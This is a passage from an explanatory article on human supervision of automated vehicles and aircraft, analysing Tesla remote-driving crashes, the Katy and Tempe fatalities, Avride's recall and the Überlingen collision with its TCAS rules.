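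The sideways error can matter more. If the car is pointing 15 degrees towards a barricade, it drifts about half a metre closer in that half-second, which could use up all the room on a street narrowed by roadworks. Seeing no effect from the first turn of the wheel, the operator may turn it further, and when both corrections arrive the car swings too far the other way. With practice, operators can learn to make a small correction and wait for it to appear on the screen.

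Delay also lengthens stopping distances. In its evaluation of Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that lets owners call their car to them with a phone app, NHTSA planned to review whether lags in the app's connection make the car travel further before it stops.

Even with a perfect connection, a remote operator would have only video to go on. Depth is hard to judge on video, so a low kerb can be hard to tell from a painted line, and the operator cannot feel the car tilt or a tyre hit an obstacle. In the July crash, a person in the driving seat would have felt the front wheels start to climb the kerb and might have braked before reaching the fence.

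Delay is an unlikely cause of the Houston crash, because at 2 mph the car moved less than half a metre in half a second. Tesla's word "hidden" suggests that the operator's state estimate was wrong and that they believed the grass was clear. Someone sitting in the car might have made the same mistake, though someone who walked the slope would probably have found the stump. The filings do not record what was on any operator's screen or how long the signals took, so the causes of all these crashes remain partly guesswork.

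### What a 10 mph limit can do

Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving substantially reduces harm. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 10 mph hits with a ninth of the energy it would at 30 mph. With moderately firm braking, it stops about 2 metres after the brakes engage, compared with about 18 metres from 30 mph. The operator also has more time to notice a mistake.

But all three cars in the table were already travelling below the limit when they crashed, and a speed cap doesn't control where a car goes. At 8 mph, a car can mount a kerb, knock down a pedestrian or roll onto a railway line. The July crash at that speed hurt the monitor.

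Waymo has a more limited tool for moving stuck cars. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, citing the company's letter to Markey, reports that specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used this outside training. Fixed angles make it harder to steer a car across a street into a fence, but they may not get a car out of a tight dead end. A collision is still possible at 2 mph, the speed at which the Tesla hit the stump.

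### Five crashes out of how many?

The five crashes do not show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over. Electrek acknowledges this but adds that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because companies do not file crash reports about interventions that prevented a crash.

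The share of remote rescues that end in a crash depends on how often the cars need a remote driver, and that number is missing. Motorhead estimates that Tesla's fully driverless robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, and counts three of the five remote-driving crashes since those cars started running in January. If all three happened during those miles, and the cars needed a remote driver once every 10,000 miles, there were about 200 rescues and one in 67 ended in a crash. If they needed one every 100 miles, there were about 20,000 rescues and one in 6,700 ended in a crash. The first rate would be alarming, but the second might be lower than a tow-truck driver's.

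Remote staff appear to have crashed far more often per mile than the driverless fleet as a whole, but the comparison is unfair to them because they take over only where the software has already failed. Even on the generous assumption that each of 20,000 rescues covered 100 metres, they drove about 1,240 miles in all and crashed roughly once every 400 miles. The fleet had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or about one every 80,000 miles, including crashes that other drivers caused. A fairer test would compare remote operators' crashes per rescue with those of employees who go out and drive the car away in person.

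Estimates of fleet size don't show how often Tesla's robotaxis get stuck. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) put the number of robotaxis at about 1,000 in October, whereas Electrek cited tracking data from June that showed 26 active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston together.

A count of remote-driver crashes based on the driver or operator type listed in Tesla's reports would miss the January crash. Tesla entered "Remote" in that field for the Houston crash but "None" for the January crash, although its own narrative of the January crash describes a remote driver at the controls. Motorhead found the same omission in one other report.

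The newsletter also found no remote-driving crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on public roads, so its lack of such crashes is no evidence that its staff would steer any better.

### Why somebody has to be able to move the car

A driverless car that stays stopped can be a hazard, for instance in front of a fire station. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Waymo cars caught in gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 had to be towed. Walford also reports that the head of NHTSA gave the industry until the end of that month to stop its cars obstructing emergency crews.

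Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September. It has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a police officer could not climb into a stranded one and drive it to the kerb, as was possible with earlier robotaxis. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, emergency crews should ring a support line or speak to staff through the car. If those staff could only advise the software, and it could not use their advice, the crew would have to wait for a truck to move the car. On a lane that carries ten vehicles a minute, half an hour's wait would hold up 300, possibly including an ambulance. Avoiding many such waits could well justify five low-speed crashes with one minor injury, but nobody outside Tesla can check this without the company's figures.

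Stuck cars could probably be freed with less risk. Both Austin cars were Model Ys, with a steering wheel and pedals, and each had an employee on board as a monitor who could see the street directly. The monitor could have changed seats and driven, which would have taken a minute or two. Cars without monitors won't have that option, but a car in a dead end could still retrace the path it came in on, since that path was passable moments earlier.

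Tesla could also run a safety filter during remote driving, so that the car brakes for anything its own cameras detect. The filings do not mention one. A filter would probably have stopped the car before it hit a fence or a barricade, but probably not before it hit a stump in long grass. Tesla's software has trouble with small obstacles even when it drives alone. Cars it was driving hit thin metal chains across car park entrances in Austin in September 2025 and in Dallas in May 2026.

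The filter would also block some rescues. If a car had stopped because its software mistook a shadow for a wall, it would brake for the shadow again when an operator tried to move it. One compromise is to let the operator overrule the filter at walking pace, after someone at the scene confirms the way is clear.

### The accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026, at about 8 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving alone in a Tesla Model 3 along Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where all drivers must turn right. The car went straight at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The driver had minor injuries.

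The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla software that steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data recovered from the car indicate that he overrode the software before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. It was still daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

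The driver told police that the software was on. Associated Press contrasted this with the finding that he had overridden it, but both can be true because a driver can override software that is still engaged. He may have believed that the software was controlling the speed.

It is not known why the driver pressed the accelerator. The NTSB gives no reason in its preliminary report and says every aspect of the crash remains under investigation. The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, fallen ill, reacted to something the software did, or meant to speed up. Mistaking the pedal would fit a long, hard press, because a driver who believes his foot is on the brake pushes harder when the car fails to slow. A medical emergency could also produce a long, hard press.

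The preliminary report also leaves open what the steering was doing. On a dry road, the tightest curve a car can follow at 70 mph has a radius of about 125 metres, and a corner between two residential streets is many times sharper. Even if the software was still steering, the car could not have made the turn at the speed it had reached with the pedal pressed.

### Why the pedal normally wins

For decades, drivers using cruise control have been able to speed up by pressing the accelerator, whatever speed the system was holding. There is good reason for this, since the driver is legally in charge and needs a control that works immediately, without a menu or a change of mode. If the software brakes for a shadow while the car is on a railway crossing, the driver can press the pedal to get off the rails. If the system had to check the driver's decision first, the car might not get off in time.

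Tesla's software makes enough mistakes that few regulators would want it to overrule an alert driver. The Associated Press describes one NHTSA investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software. Another, covering 3.2 million cars, concerns the software's failure to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility.

A pedal pressed by mistake sends the same signal as one pressed on purpose, so the car has to use other evidence, such as what is in front of it, to tell them apart.

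### A narrow exception for pedal mistakes

Regulators have begun to allow for this in one situation where the evidence is unusually clear. UN Regulation 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error", took effect in 2025 and covers passenger cars with automatic transmission. In its basic test, the car stands still with an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres ahead, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it avoids the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h (5 mph) and at least 30% more slowly than it would have without the system.

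The rule needs both numbers because which one is stricter depends on how far the car has travelled. A car that accelerates at 4 metres per second squared reaches about 12.5 km/h after 1.5 metres, so the 8 km/h ceiling requires a cut of more than a third. After only 1 metre, the car reaches about 10 km/h, and the 30% requirement is stricter, reducing the speed to about 7 km/h.

Japan will require such systems in new domestic cars from September 2028 and in imported ones a year later. The regulation does not apply in the United States, which sets its own vehicle standards. Even if it had applied, it would not have required the car to intervene in Katy, because the Model 3 was already moving and was far more than 1.5 metres from the house when it began to speed up.

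The limits on the rule keep false interventions rare. A driver who is stationary with a wall a metre ahead rarely has a good reason to press the accelerator to the floor, so overriding the driver is nearly always right. If a hanging branch triggers the rule by mistake, the driver loses a few seconds.

Pressing the pedal fully at speed is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because people do it to overtake or to join fast traffic. If one such press in 100,000 is an error, software that catches every error but misjudges one intended press in 1,000 would wrongly block about 100 presses for each mistaken one it stops. The forklift supervisor faced the same break-even problem, but here the machine is supervising the person.

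A milder rule might still be worth having, such as one that capped a car at 40 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, however hard the driver pressed the accelerator. At 40 mph the Model 3 would have carried about a third of the energy it had at 70. The cap would cause problems for drivers whose cars had the wrong limit on the map. In Texas, where slower frontage roads run right beside many motorways, a car on the motorway could apply the frontage road's limit and hold its driver at 40 among traffic doing 70. A second full press of the accelerator could release the cap, but a driver pumping the accelerator in the belief that it was the brake would release it too.

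## Tempe, 2018: a test car whose emergency braking was left to the human monitor

In Katy, a driver's foot overrode the software. Eight years earlier, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to catch the software's mistakes. The software delayed braking to give the operator time to act, but she was looking down.

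### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, about 107 metres ahead. With full braking, it could have stopped in about 21 metres. The timeline comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

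| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No change |
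| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | No change | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | Alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
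| 0.02 | No change | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg until the crash, but its estimates of what she was and where she was going were wrong. It predicted an object's path from the object's recent positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software lost the record of this movement each time it reclassified her. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough to predict her path, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could infer that she was crossing only from her movement, and only if her classification stayed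 the same for long enough.

Uber had trained its operators for this hazard on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company was therefore relying on operators to handle a common situation that it had not designed the software to account for.

### One second for the operator to act

Uber limited what its software could do in an emergency, which it defined as a situation where avoiding a crash required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it did this because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently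 when there was no need.

If the hazard remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency, yet the car did not alert her when the one-second wait began. The alarm came a second later, a fifth of a second before impact.

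Removing the wait by itself would probably not have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Full braking, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage, would have reduced it to about 20 mph, with about a quarter of the energy of the actual impact.

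### What the Volvo's own brakes would probably have done

The car also had a factory-fitted Volvo system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for this: their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between two sets of commands.

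With Volvo's system off and Uber's software restricted, the operator was the main protection left in an emergency. Her presence probably made it easier to start testing before solving the technical problems. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved them by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority. Volvo's braking then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

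Volvo simulated the crash with its system active and no response from the driver. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and engaged the brakes at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of 20 simulations that varied Herzberg's speed and angle, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Those results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provides some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

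An automatic brake is most useful alongside a person because the two can fail at different times. The operator spent about 34% of the drive looking down. If she would have prevented every potential crash while looking up and none while looking down, she alone would have missed about 34% of them. If Volvo's brakes prevented 85%, in line with 17 out of 20, and worked equally well wherever she was looking, only about 5% would still have happened with both in place.

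More automatic braking could also have caused crashes. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. Cars that brake hard for imaginary obstacles would have more of these collisions, though most would do far less harm than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what the change would do at 45 mph.

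### The operator's attention and Uber's supervision

Investigators used video from inside the car to determine where the operator was looking. In the last three minutes she looked towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest look down came earlier in the trip and lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

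The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. This estimate allows for the bend before the crash site, where drivers do not usually look far outside their lane. In a test at the scene, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, but the observing officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

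Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings in the nine months she had worked there. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

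Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then had the person in the driver's seat record them on a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. This left only one person to watch the road and made it easier for that person to use a phone unnoticed. Recording events also sometimes required the operator to look away from the road.

After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The system also alerts a supervisor.

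### The dispute over blame

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminally charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had said that the programme was only playing in the background and that she was looking at work messages on another phone.

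The case against her was that she had one main task, knew that phones were forbidden and had plenty of time to see Herzberg. The strongest defence of her conduct is that the task was hard to do well. The car had completed the same loop again and again, and she had to stay ready for a rare failure without doing any of the driving. The NTSB wrote of such monitoring that "humans are very poor at this task".

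The investigators described her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency, and both descriptions seem partly right. Streaming a television programme is a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that affects people who are trying to concentrate. But a company with 254 operators in Tempe alone, and 18 known phone violations, should have expected that one of them would be looking away when the software failed. Even if she was responsible, it was unreasonable for the company to depend so heavily on her attention.

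### Looking at the road is not always enough

Experiments suggest that better discipline would solve only part of the problem. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo published three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, and many seemed to expect the car to avoid it.

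People on a test track may trust the researchers to keep them safe, so the rate on a public road could be lower. The finding still matters for Tempe because Uber told its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who sees a pedestrian must first decide whether the software has detected her too, and waiting to find out uses up braking time.

A 2019 review by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that made them look away. Many of these studies used an alarm to prompt the driver, whereas the Uber operator had to notice the danger herself. When an attentive person has between two and four seconds to respond, an average of 2.7 leaves little margin.

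Taking over in time does not guarantee a good outcome either. In one of Uber's earlier crashes, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025, including 303 sideswipes between light vehicles travelling in the same direction. The test car struck the other vehicle in 8 of the 24 sideswipes where an operator had deliberately taken over beforehand, and in 1 of the 30 where the software was still driving with an operator on board.

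The operators probably faced harder situations from the start, as Tesla's remote drivers did, though bad steering in a hurry could also explain the difference. Espeland makes no claims about safety, and the figures are not enough to determine how many of the eight crashes the software would have avoided on its own.

### Avride's 16 crashes with an operator on board

Eight years after Tempe, companies still rely on people in the driver's seat to catch software errors. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. In every case, Avride's software was driving with an operator in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects.

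An operator may have very little time to intervene, as a December 2025 crash in Dallas shows. According to a copy of the filing on Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car came up behind a parked pickup truck and began moving into the left lane, where a van was travelling. The filing lists the car's speed as 20 mph. If the gap between the car and the van was one metre and the car moved sideways at one metre per second, the operator had one second to notice and correct the mistake.

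Avride made a similar point when it recalled the software in all 223 of its vehicles in August. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says sudden sideways movements could leave operators with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". It also says the software could make these movements "with high confidence", so requests for help would not have prevented them.

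Lack of time explains some of the other crashes less convincingly. A stopped vehicle or an object partly blocking the lane is often visible for several seconds, and the recall covers only sideways movements. Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users set off many of them. That may be true, but a low speed usually gives an operator more time to stop for something ahead.

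Avride says that software updates between January and March 2026 fixed the fault by restricting lane changes. A further update, which Avride was still installing in August, warns the operator of a possible sideways collision. In Tempe, Uber's software did not give the operator this kind of information for a crucial second, though a warning is useful only if it leaves the operator time to react.

According to The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months*, an Avride operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. Crash reports leave out successful interventions, as they do for Tesla's remote rescues, so this figure doesn't show how often operators prevented a crash. The list would show the same 16 crashes whether the operators had prevented none or had prevented 144, which would be nine out of every ten that the software would otherwise have caused.

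Records of takeovers and near misses could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if engineers simulated what the car would have done without the operator. Avride used such records in its own review, but the recall report gives no figures from them. The report also refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA's opening document refers to 16, so even the number of failures that operators did not prevent is uncertain.

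## Überlingen, 2002: the controller and the collision alarm give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany had an air traffic controller and a cockpit alarm to help them avoid a collision, whereas Avride's operators had to recognize the danger themselves. With less than 45 seconds left before a collision, the controller ordered the crew to descend, and then the alarm instructed them to climb. They descended. The pilots of a cargo plane on a crossing path also descended, as their own alarm instructed, and the two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

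### How the alarm works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a backup for when controllers and pilots have missed a conflict. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries from other aircraft and from ground radar. TCAS sends such queries. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS works out the distance from the reply's delay and the bearing from a directional antenna. It compares successive replies to calculate how quickly the two aircraft are closing, and every second it recalculates the time left until their closest approach.

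BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account of the collision, gives the TCAS warning times for high altitude. If two aircraft are going to pass too close, a recorded voice announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds beforehand, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds the voice gives a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet a minute, but never to turn.

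When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and their pilots have 30 seconds to climb or descend. If both crews obey, one aircraft climbs 750 feet, the other descends 750 feet, and they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, they still pass 750 feet apart. But if that crew does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft move 750 feet in the same direction and are at the same altitude again.

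### One controller, two desks

The controller worked in Zurich, where the Swiss air navigation company handled this part of German airspace. The second controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a usual practice on quiet nights that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport was using the second frequency.

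Technicians were also upgrading the control centre's systems. Their work had disabled the on-screen alert that normally warns of a conflict two minutes ahead, and cut the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, but the backup phone system had a fault. Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Their rules did not let them warn the crews directly without the agreement of the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

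Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, approaching each other at right angles. The controller had until 21:33:49 (Universal Time) to keep them properly separated by ordering one to descend, but he gave the order a minute late.

### The last 50 seconds

At 21:34:42, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits. The crew of the airliner, a Tupolev Tu-154M, had been following the other aircraft, a Boeing 757, on their display for more than a minute. Seven seconds after the announcement, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The message took nearly eight seconds, and before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command, told the pilot at the controls to descend.

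At 21:34:56, just as that pilot pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's alarm sounded "climb, climb" and the Boeing's sounded "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while the copilot was in the lavatory, began descending within about two seconds.

An extra copilot with no official role on the flight was sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots. He pointed out that the alarm's instruction was to climb, and the instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The pilot pulled back on the column, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper. Then the controller, who had heard no reply to his first order to descend, repeated it, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

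The controller added that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, meaning ahead and to the right, at 36,000 feet. It was in fact ahead and to the left, and already descending. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot said it was on the left.

The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and turned back to the Airbus. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's pilots reported that they were descending on a TCAS advisory. The radio channel had been too busy for them to report sooner, and the controller did not hear the report. Five seconds later the Tupolev's alarm sounded "increase climb", and the copilot again pointed out the instruction to climb. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet.

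### What each party knew, and how old it was

The table shows the situation at 21:35:13, when the controller misreported which side the Boeing was on. The pilots' beliefs are partly inferred from what they said and did.

| | State estimate | Age of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Boeing level at 36,000 feet, to the Tupolev's right | Radar picture about 1 second old, renewed every 12 seconds |
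| Tupolev's instructor | Boeing staying at 36,000 feet, position unclear | Altitude just received from the controller; alarm's first "climb" 17 seconds old |
| Boeing's pilots | Tupolev close, and presumably climbing | Advisory 17 seconds old; copilot's sighting 8 seconds old |
| TCAS computers | Both aircraft descending at nearly the same altitude | About 1 second |

The controller's radar data was recent but misleading. It showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, close enough to 36,000 to look level, while the BFU puts its real altitude at about 35,600. The descent became visible only at the next update, eight seconds before the collision, when he was busy with the Airbus. The outdated data does not explain why he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at two o'clock, to their right, because it had been on their left throughout.

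More importantly, he also did not know that TCAS had given both crews advisories. His first order was sensible when he began to speak, since both aircraft were level and either could have changed altitude. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the standard separation. But during the eight seconds he took to give the order, TCAS issued an advisory for the Boeing to descend as well, which made the order wrong.

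The crews could therefore have avoided the collision if both had obeyed the controller or both had obeyed the collision alarm. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the investigators and found that the alarm's first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

A rule that crews must always obey the controller over the alarm would have been much harder to apply, because the controller had spoken only to the Tupolev. The Boeing's captain would have had to decide whether the controller was dealing with the conflict or had missed it, and ignore the alarm only if he was dealing with it. Crews can follow a rule that puts the alarm first without knowing what the controller has told the other aircraft. That rule also covers the cases TCAS exists for, in which the controller has not noticed the conflict.

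### Why obeying the controller looked reasonable

According to the Tupolev's operations manual, the most important ways to avoid a collision were looking out of the window and correctly following controllers' instructions, while TCAS was "an additional instrument". A table in the manual presented the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation. But the manual also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory, which is the strongest point against the instructor's decision.

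The international rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets them, warned in one document that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. In another it described advisories as assistance and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. European regulators had advised pilots in 1998 to follow the advisory when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but this was only guidance. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

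Timing and training also made the Tupolev's crew more likely to follow the controller. His order came first, the crew were expecting to have to move, and the aircraft was starting down when the alarm called for a climb. He then repeated the order and gave an altitude for the other aircraft that made descending sound safe. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised responding to an advisory in a simulator, and neither pilot is known to have received a real one that called for a manoeuvre. Both of the Boeing's pilots had done simulator training, the captain only the week before.

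The crew could see the Boeing's lights, but on a moonless night at that height they had nothing to judge its altitude or path against. By the time they could tell by eye that the aircraft were going to collide, it was too late to prevent it.

### The warning from Japan, and the new rule

Seventeen months earlier, the same conflict between controller and alarm had nearly caused a far worse accident. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging south-west of Tokyo with 677 people on board. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's order and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both jets descended. The 747's captain saw the other jet in time and dived beneath it, injuring 100 people on the 747.

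It was daylight in Japan, and the captain could judge the other aircraft's path at the last moment. The Tupolev's crew were flying at night and had no such chance. ICAO had still not settled whether pilots should follow the controller or the collision alarm when the two conflicted.

ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, describes the duty as immediate, whatever the controller has cleared or ordered.

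In 2002, controllers were already required to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported an advisory. But this rule works only if the report reaches the controller, and at Überlingen it did not. Under the new rule, pilots can act correctly even if the controller never learns of the advisory.

This requires pilots to show something close to the automation bias that Article 14 warns against. But with 35 seconds left, they have no time to check the advisory properly, and they cannot see what the other crew's alarm is instructing, the most important fact.

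### How well pilots comply

Pilots still often respond late or too weakly. In a study for Eurocontrol, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Of the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they could assess the response to 1,032.

By the stricter method, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of TCAS instructions after eight seconds. This test is slightly unfair, because the designers of TCAS allow pilots five seconds to react and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who responded as the designers assume would therefore narrowly fail. After 12 seconds the figure was 55%. A second method, which also counts a change that is on course to be sufficient, gave 55% at eight seconds.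 In another 31% of cases, the pilots were moving the right way but too gently.

The two methods differ most on the error that caused the Überlingen collision. Under the stricter one, about a third of responses counted as opposite to the advisory, compared with 1% under the more lenient one. Most of the difference comes from advisories to level off, because the stricter method can count an aircraft that is still climbing as doing the opposite, even if its pilots are already slowing the climb. Michalski and Drozdowski think the stricter method probably over-counts, and the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

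Pilots complied least often with plain instructions to climb or descend. By either method, they followed at most about a third of these correctly, and by the second method, they had not responded at all after eight seconds in nearly a quarter of cases.

Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a Eurocontrol survey covering the five years to 2017, about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory had been involved in a case where the crew did not follow it properly, according to *TCAS RA Survey*. A pilot who climbs too slowly probably remembers complying, which would explain part of the gap. The main reason for not following advisories was having seen the other aircraft, according to *TCAS RA not followed*, a leaflet on a survey of 3,800 pilots by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA.

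That can be a good reason in daylight, if the pilots are looking at the right aircraft and judge its path correctly. It never justifies doing the opposite, because the other crew may have only just begun a manoeuvre that their own computer called for.

### Letting the autopilot do it

Some manufacturers have responded by automating the manoeuvre. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to follow the collision alarm's advisories automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly, according to the news report *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, and the manoeuvre is much gentler than the automatic recoveries that pull fighter aircraft out of a dive.

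Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, compared automation with other ways to improve compliance. On average, pilots complied for almost 97% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic manoeuvres raised the share of full compliance but worked much less well when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because flying towards the other aircraft's level can look dangerous, but this is a guess.

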